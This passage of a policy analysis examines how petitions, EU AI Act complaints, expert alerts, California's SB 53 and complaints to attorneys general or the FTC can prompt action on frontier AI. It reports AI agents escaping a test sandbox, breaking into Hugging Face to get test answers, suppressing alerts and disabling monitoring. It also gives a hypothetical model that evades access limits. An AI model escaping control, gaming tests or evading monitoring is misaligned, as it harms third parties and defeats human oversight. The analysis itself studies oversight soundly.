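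The difference probably depends largely on who files and why. A drug company can profit from a bad petition, while a conservation group gains little from protecting a species that is already safe. Walters' finding that agencies prefer modest changes to ambitious ones also seems relevant. Adding a species to a list is a routine decision under an existing law, but regulating frontier AI would be a much more ambitious change.

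### Where to file a petition on frontier AI

No American agency has general authority over the safety of frontier AI models. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examined whether the government could use existing laws to track and license advanced models and the hardware for building them. Their short answer was "no", but they identified five powers that could do part of the job. Four of these are largely beyond the reach of an APA petition:

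- The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from companies. The Commerce Department used it in 2024 to require reports on safety tests, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Act exempts its regulations from the APA, and its main powers were due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed them.
- Export controls let the Commerce Department require licences to send software and technical data abroad. Congress exempted these controls from the APA's provisions on both petitions and judicial review.
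- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows sanctions against foreign threats. It gives its powers to the President, who is not an "agency" under the APA.
- Conditions on federal funding could require AI companies to meet safety standards in return for government contracts. The APA's petition right does not cover matters relating to contracts and grants.

A campaign group can still write to the officials in charge of these powers, but the APA would not oblige them to reply.

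The fifth power belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. It accepts rulemaking petitions and complaints about individual AI developers. Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC might use its powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them to license models. To ban a practice as unfair, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. That would be hard to show for a model still in training. FTC rulemaking also involves more steps than ordinary rulemaking and often takes years.

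A petition for a narrow rule would have the best chance of success. For instance, a group could ask the FTC to require developers that advertise their safety tests to keep records supporting their claims. A petition for a full licensing system would face the objection that Congress never clearly gave the agency such a power, as the EPA has argued against its own climate rules.

Other regulators can deal with particular uses of AI. NHTSA covers automated driving, the FDA covers AI in medical devices, and the NRC could act if a nuclear plant used an unsafe AI system. None of them can stop a developer from training or releasing a general-purpose model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most relevant technical knowledge, but it tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot order a company to do anything. Unless Congress passes one of the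 pending AI bills, a petitioner worried about frontier models in general has no obvious regulator to approach.

The AI petitions that people have filed reflect these limits. In 2023 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to address deceptive AI-generated content in political advertising. In September 2024 the commission declined to make a new rule, but issued guidance that its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. Also in 2024, the Copyright Office rejected a petition to protect researchers who bypass technical restrictions to study bias and other problems in generative AI. It concluded that copyright law was not the main obstacle to their work.

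The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received a more unusual request on August 7, 2026. *Petition for Rulemaking to Establish a Regulatory Pathway for Qualified Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar, 2026) asked the SEC to let AI systems qualify for work such as securities research and, where the law permits, investment advice. The petitioner, Ali Afshar, founded an organisation called Age Reversal Unity. He named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers as possible applicants, but nothing in the petition suggests that any of them supports it.

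Afshar proposed that each system pass an examination and operate through a company that accepts legal responsibility for it. The system would also be tested for false information, malicious instructions and market manipulation, and the SEC could suspend or revoke its authorisation. These conditions address safety only as it concerns investors, and the petition mainly aims to allow more uses of AI. It would not address the risk that a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

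The SEC lists the petition alongside requests about stock exchange rules and construction defects in new homes. It has no fixed deadline to answer and may well refuse. But Afshar also asked that, if the SEC lacks the authority to act, it identify any laws Congress would have to change. Someone petitioning an agency about frontier AI could make the same request, and could challenge the answer in court if the agency had misread its powers.

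## Complaints and expert alerts under the EU AI Act

The European Union has a regulator with legal power over frontier models in general, which American petitioners lack. The EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from them, test their models and fine them.

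Under Article 53 of the Act, providers must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

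### Four ways to reach the AI Office

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | What the user gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint | Anyone | AI systems, but not the duties of model providers | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Article 89(2) complaint | Downstream providers | A model provider's breach of Articles 53 to 55 | The same, plus a chance to comment before the Commission closes any proceedings the complaint started |
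| Article 90 qualified alert | The scientific panel | A model that poses a concrete risk at EU level or may qualify as having systemic risk | No guarantee of action |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to a provider | Breaches by model providers and by providers of some AI systems | Updates through a secure inbox |

Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, a body that polices products on sale in the EU. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not require it to make a decision or give a reasoned answer.

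The AI Office acts as that authority for two groups of AI systems. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT would normally belong to the first group. Complaints about most other systems go to national authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, and the AI Office may forward a complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

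The second channel is for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models. They complain by emailing a signed form, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on July 31. They must explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess it. The Commission promises to examine the complaint confidentially, but it sets itself no deadline and does not promise to explain a decision not to act, unlike a British regulator answering a super-complaint.

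The whistleblower tool is older. The Commission launched it in November 2025 for people such as employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them report, upload documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. An insider like George Galatis at the Millstone nuclear plant could use it with less risk to his job.

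EU law has protected these whistleblowers against retaliation since August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). That protection may not help an engineer in San Francisco much, because an American employer would probably dispute that EU employment protections apply.

### Can a campaign group or rival developer complain about a model?

A campaign group has no formal right to complain about a model itself. Article 85 refers to infringements of the whole Act, but the AI Office's complaint tool excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers. Only downstream providers can use the separate channel for those articles. A group could complain, for example, that a chatbot fails to tell users they are talking to a machine, but not that the developer of the underlying model skipped a safety evaluation.

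The Commission's original draft gave people affected by AI no right to complain to a regulator. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) listed the enforcement regime among the features that caused "significant concern". The final law added a right to complain in Article 85, which largely answers the criticism for AI systems. The law also added rules for general-purpose models, which the draft had not covered, but gave only downstream providers the right to complain about breaches of those rules.

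A rival developer can complain only if it is also a downstream provider, meaning that it offers a system containing the other company's model. Many large developers have no reason to do this. A smaller developer might qualify, for instance if it sells a product that can switch between its own model and a competitor's.

A campaign group could also publish a free chatbot built on a frontier model and argue that this made it a downstream provider, since the Act treats an organisation as a provider even if it gives its system away. The Commission might well reject this argument if the chatbot existed only to give the group standing to file a complaint. The developer could cut off the group's access to the model, and the approach would not work for a model that its developer has not released to outside companies.

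Private parties also have two indirect routes to the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, national market surveillance authorities can ask the AI Office to investigate a model provider in some circumstances. A group could therefore complain to a national authority about an AI system and hope that the authority asks the AI Office to investigate the underlying model. Civil society groups sit on the Act's Advisory Forum, which in November elected the deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs. Neither route obliges the AI Office to open a case.

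Even companies with a clear right to complain may hesitate. PPC Land points out that a downstream provider must name itself, and that the company it accuses can see the file when defending itself. Suppose a better-controlled model would be worth €200,000 to a small software company, and a complaint would raise the chance of getting one by 20 percentage points. The expected gain is €40,000, so filing looks worthwhile if preparing the complaint costs €15,000. But a 2% chance that the developer responds by ending a relationship worth €2 million would raise the expected cost to €55,000, and the company would do better not to file. Article 89 does not prohibit this kind of retaliation.

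### Following a complaint through the Act

A hypothetical Dutch company uses an American developer's model in a product that maintains hospital computer systems. During testing, its engineers find that the model repeatedly gets around limits on which systems it is allowed to access. The developer's documentation mentions no test for this behaviour. The company complains that the developer has broken Article 55 by failing to assess and mitigate a systemic risk.

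The AI Office would probably begin with a request for information under Article 91, which could cover the developer's safety documentation and anything else the office needs to assess compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending the request, the AI Office could hold a structured dialogue, the Act's term for formal talks with a provider.

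If the answers were insufficient, the AI Office could test the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. The same article allows evaluations to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the same level of access as the developer's employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

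This is a large change from May 2026, when the Commission depended on developers' consent. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not given access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

The Commission could then request measures under Article 93. Its general power to make a provider comply mentions only Articles 53 and 54, the latter of which concerns the representatives that foreign providers must appoint in the EU. Poor risk mitigation falls under Article 55, so the Commission would need another ground. It could request mitigation measures if an evaluation had raised what the European Commission's *Article 93* calls a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It could also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, where "necessary and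 appropriate". The outcome of a complaint like the Dutch company's could therefore depend on the evaluation.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The developer would first receive the Commission's preliminary findings and have at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

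The process could take a long time, since neither the Act nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for finishing a case. But in an urgent case the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it formally opens proceedings. It needs only a preliminary finding of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. Article 93 does not mention interim measures, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted.

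The Dutch company would have little control over these steps. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission "may" open proceedings after a complaint but does not have to. When negotiators revised the Act, one draft would have required the AI Office to open a case whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but the next draft made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

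If the Commission opened proceedings because of a company's complaint and later decided to close them without a fine, it would have to let that company comment first. A company whose complaint never led to proceedings has no such right. In EU competition cases, by contrast, if the Commission rejects a formal complaint, it must issue a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. A company dissatisfied with how the Commission handled its AI Act complaint could go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot order the Commission to act.

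### How Article 93(3) produces safety commitments

A case can end with commitments from the provider instead of an order or a fine. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider whose model has systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments to mitigate that risk. The Commission may then issue a decision that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action".

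In the hospital example, the developer might promise to test the model against attempts to bypass its restrictions before every major release, let an outside laboratory repeat the tests, and suspend certain functions if the model failed. The dialogue could begin before the Commission had proved any breach, so the developer could avoid a formal finding against it. The Commission would get a result sooner and avoid a long court case.

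An invented calculation shows why a developer might make a substantial offer. Suppose it has €4 billion in annual EU sales. It sees a 30% chance of a €200 million fine and a 5% chance of losing six months of those sales. Its expected loss, in millions of euros, is:

0.3 × 200 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 160

The developer should therefore prefer any commitments that cost less than €160 million. Most of that figure comes from the small chance of losing access to the market, so Article 93(3) will probably work best if developers believe that the Commission would restrict a model. The developer will still offer the cheapest package it thinks the Commission will accept, which could leave much of the public risk in place unless the AI Office has enough technical knowledge to reject a weak offer.

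Commitments could go further than orders. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), an antitrust case about the diamond trade, the EU's highest court accepted that a company may offer concessions beyond what the Commission could have imposed. If the courts took the same view of the AI Act, a developer could promise safeguards that its legal duties do not clearly require.

However, Article 93(3) does not require the Commission to publish proposed commitments or invite comments on them. In antitrust cases, the Commission must publish a summary and allow at least a month for responses. A downstream complainant has a right to comment only if the Commission has opened proceedings, and the structured dialogue can take place before then. A complaint could therefore lead to commitments that the complainant had no chance to criticise.

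The penalty for breaking a commitment is also less certain than it should be. Article 101 does not list a broken commitment as a separate ground for a fine, although the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, does. The Commission might argue that breaking a commitment amounts to ignoring a requested measure. Otherwise it can reopen the case, as the implementing regulation expressly allows, and then prove the original breach. An exporter that breaks an anti-dumping price undertaking faces duties much more directly.

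The Commission can also reopen a case if the developer gave it misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The second ground is especially useful for frontier AI, since a safeguard that worked at release may fail once users connect the model to new tools. But a commitment about one model might not cover its successor unless the decision said so. As of late November 2026, the Commission had not announced any commitments under Article 93(3).

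### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert only if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.

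An alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Only the panel as a body can issue an alert, so a worried member must first persuade colleagues. After an alert, the Commission may request information, evaluate the model and seek measures. It must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not have to open a case.

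An alert can cover dangers that a complaint cannot, because an alert does not require an allegation that anyone broke a rule. The panel can also include in an alert information it gathered on its own initiative. This gives campaign groups and researchers a reason to send it evidence, but they have no right to make the panel consider it.

British super-complainants such as Which? have their own staff and public profile, whereas the panel's members serve part-time on a body that works closely with the regulator. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without a separate call for applicants. This would give it good evaluators quickly, but a member who had voted for an alert might then have to test whether the alert was correct.

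The panel's members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on October 9, and its second regular meeting on November 23.

At the November meeting, the AI Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions. Members discussed how to begin work on model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members had also contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, the panel has apparently had more influence by giving advice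 than by issuing formal alerts.

No qualified alert or downstream complaint was publicly known by late November 2026. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, so it may have received some without announcing them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 29, less than a month after its powers took effect. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance.

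In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on November 6. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that, as Virkkunen explained, the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their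 safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission always starts with information requests and could also open investigations. Press accounts had already called the requests an "investigation", but she seems to have meant a more formal step. By late November, the Commission had not announced a fine, recall or restriction on either company's models.

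### Models that are still in testing

The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing, which could decide how much it can do about the most dangerous models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents, because the agents were taking part in tests.

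A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The Commission has a reasonable argument, since the exemption excludes testing in "real world conditions" and an agent inside another company's computers is in the real world. The lawyers can reply that this wording was meant for deliberate trials, and that a developer does not place a model on the market by losing control of it. The exemption is a weaker defence if the escaped agent used a model already on sale in Europe. No court has ruled on these questions.

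OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes promises to mitigate risks and report incidents. The Commission can ask whether they kept those promises even while the scope of the Act is in dispute, but a voluntary code is a much weaker basis for action than clear legal authority.

A model in internal testing normally has no downstream providers, so nobody can complain about it under Article 89(2). An employee could still use the whistleblower tool, and the scientific panel could try to issue an alert, because Article 90 does not expressly require the model to be on the market. But if the lawyers are right, the AI Office might have no power to act on a well-founded warning until the model is released.

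### How much did private filings cause?

Private filings do not appear to have caused any of the enforcement steps so far. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quoted a Commission official as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, which limits what the Commission can learn from any reporting duty.

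The timing also suggests that complaints did not prompt the requests. The downstream channel opened on July 31 and the first requests went out 29 days later, which left little time for a company to prepare a complaint and for the AI Office to act on it. The requests about training data have a simpler explanation, because the AI Office could check for itself which companies had published a summary. An anonymous tip could have contributed to some of the safety questions, but nothing public suggests that one did.

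The scientific panel's influence is easier to trace because its members supplied questions for the later requests. But they did so when the AI Office was already dealing with the incidents, and they did not issue an alert.

Campaign groups have relied on public pressure. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, and to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results instead of relying on self-declarations. Nobody was obliged to answer the letter. A downstream provider could have raised some of these concerns in a formal complaint, an option the groups did not have.

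## Complaints to attorneys general and the FTC about AI developers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Office, but state attorneys general can investigate and sue AI companies on the public's behalf. The FTC can do much the same nationally under consumer protection law. Anyone can complain to these authorities at almost no cost, but the authorities don't have to act on the complaint.

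### What SB 53 gives private parties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law written specifically for frontier AI. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and imposes its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

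The law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". The report must give the date, describe what happened, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved a model the developer was using internally.

Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review reports from the public. It does not have to reply to the person who filed, open a case or explain why it did nothing. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary, without identifying details, of the incidents it has reviewed. A report from the public that the office never reviews could therefore leave no public record.

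The definition of an incident is also narrow. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. An outsider could rarely establish all of this. The owner of a server that an AI agent broke into would know about the break-in, but probably not whether the agent had deceived its developer.

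SB 53 also helps private parties by protecting whistleblowers. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. A software engineer with no responsibility for safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct.

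Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, removing safety and liability provisions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar model. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The attorney general brings the cases, and the Act creates no private right to sue. Illinois's SB 315 also appears to rely on the attorney general for enforcement. A campaign group in any of the three states can supply evidence but cannot require the state to make a decision.

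### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company classifies and manages dangerous capabilities.

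The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this release broke the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so such a failure could lead to a penalty.

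OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

The dispute was therefore about what the framework meant and what the model could do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

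None of this proves a violation. A court might interpret an unclear promise against the company that drafted it, as courts often do with contracts, or it might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 also excuses misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. And a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have settled the question in advance by rewriting one sentence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low "floor" for this reason.

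The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By late November it had announced no action over the release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the office found no violation, is still investigating or never looked. If the Midas Project had been able to file a British super-complaint on February 10, the regulator would have had to publish a reasoned response by mid-May.

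The public reporting channel would not have helped because it covers only incidents, and releasing a model without promised safeguards is not an incident until something goes wrong.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

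State officials moved quickly once the attack became public:

- **July 21:** OpenAI announces the incident
- **August 3:** fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI
- **Late August:** Alabama's attorney general issues a subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers
- **Early September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces a formal investigation
- **September 30:** Bonta serves his own subpoena
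- **November 16:** California sues

The attorney general of Iowa led the August letter, in which the fifteen officials told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of evidence and to protect employees who reported wrongdoing (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked it to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could test them safely. They warned that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, but the letter itself could not force the company to stop testing.

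Alabama went further and issued a subpoena under its law on deceptive trade practices. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains sixteen requests, covering the attack, any other break-ins by OpenAI's models and the safety measures in place during testing. It also orders OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing and to hand over the related documents. This could reveal internal warnings even if no employee had contacted the state, but it would also give the state the names of people who may have preferred to stay anonymous.

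Bonta had approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding safety commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law.

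### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco Superior Court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

The first claim falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. The Midas Project had made a similar accusation nine months earlier, but about the release of a particular model.

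The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights shared by a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the benefits to society of testing models without proper safeguards cannot justify the risk to everyone who depends on the internet. It also cites other incidents, including one in June in which OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites.

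The state is asking the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance
- impose a civil penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation
- make OpenAI return any money or property it obtained through unfair competition
- make it give up any profits from the violations

The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every person who saw a misleading safety claim, a million readers could in theory produce a penalty of $5 billion. Courts can set a lower amount per violation, but they do sometimes count this way. In a California case about pelvic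 mesh implants, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million because the courts counted its misleading communications individually.

The state did not name SB 53 as one of the two legal grounds in the complaint's caption, even though that law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 may still matter, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law. The older laws probably suited the state better because they cover attacks that injured nobody and allow a court to order changes to how a company operates, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for penalties. A court order or court-approved settlement could impose binding rules on how OpenAI tests its models.

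OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told reporters that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

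NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they should not have. But California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, and that accusation does not depend on how common the technical problem is. The state claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on any of these allegations.

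### What prompted the states to act

The fifteen attorneys general said they were relying on "public reporting". Their letter cites OpenAI's own announcement, Hugging Face's technical report and several news articles, above all one by Reuters. The Alabama subpoena draws on the same announcement, report and Reuters article. None of the officials mentioned a complaint from a campaign group, a rival company or a customer.

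Similarly, the introduction to California's complaint, which summarises the state's case, mentions no private complaint. As evidence of the danger, it quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control, but it does not suggest that their warning started the case. According to NPR, the allegations draw on reports that include OpenAI's own disclosures. The Associated Press says Bonta used two of these disclosures from the autumn. In the first, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in the second that more capable models are harder to supervise.

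Private parties still supplied much of the information. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to the FBI. That report is the closest thing in this case to a private filing. Reuters relied on people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who described disconnected monitoring systems and notes an agent had left on how to escape the company's controls. These sources could perhaps have gone to the attorney general under SB 53's whistleblower rules. Whether or not any did, their accounts reached the fifteen officials through the press.

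The attorney general's office may have received complaints that it has not disclosed, but the public record is enough to explain the state's actions. An AI company had admitted that its agents broke into another company, and the story was already world news. Most state attorneys general are elected, so officials of both parties had an obvious reason to respond. All fifteen signatories of the August letter were Republicans, and Bonta is a Democrat.

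A quieter danger might not get the same response. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents. If so, outsiders could have complained about only a third of them at most, and the state learned the full number only because it was already investigating. (IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.)

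Another problem is that the state relied on OpenAI's own disclosures for evidence, so a company may avoid a lawsuit by not publishing its failures. SB 53's duty to report incidents reduces this problem, but only for incidents that meet the law's narrow definition. After suing, Bonta's office invited anyone with relevant information to submit it online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

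Leaving enforcement to one official is also risky because that official may have reasons to hold back. The Los Angeles Times reported that the AI industry attracted $366 billion in venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a different attorney general might not have, and SB 53 would give the public no way to challenge that choice.

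Some groups have sued AI developers directly instead of waiting for officials to act. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups filed suit against five leading AI companies on November 12, four days before California sued, to halt further development. A court must address a lawsuit, while an attorney general can ignore a complaint. But the groups must first show they have a right to sue, and courts rarely halt an entire line of business before a trial.

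### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can ask the FTC to investigate, and the agency has no standard form for these requests. It does not have to give the filer a decision, and it normally keeps its investigations confidential. If it refuses to enforce, courts presume that they cannot review the refusal.

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a complaint with the FTC about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The group alleged that the model was biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. It asked the FTC to investigate, block further commercial releases of GPT-4 and require independent assessments of future products.

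In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a 20-page demand for information about its data security and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The complaint may have contributed to the decision to investigate, since it raised some of the same issues and came less than four months earlier.

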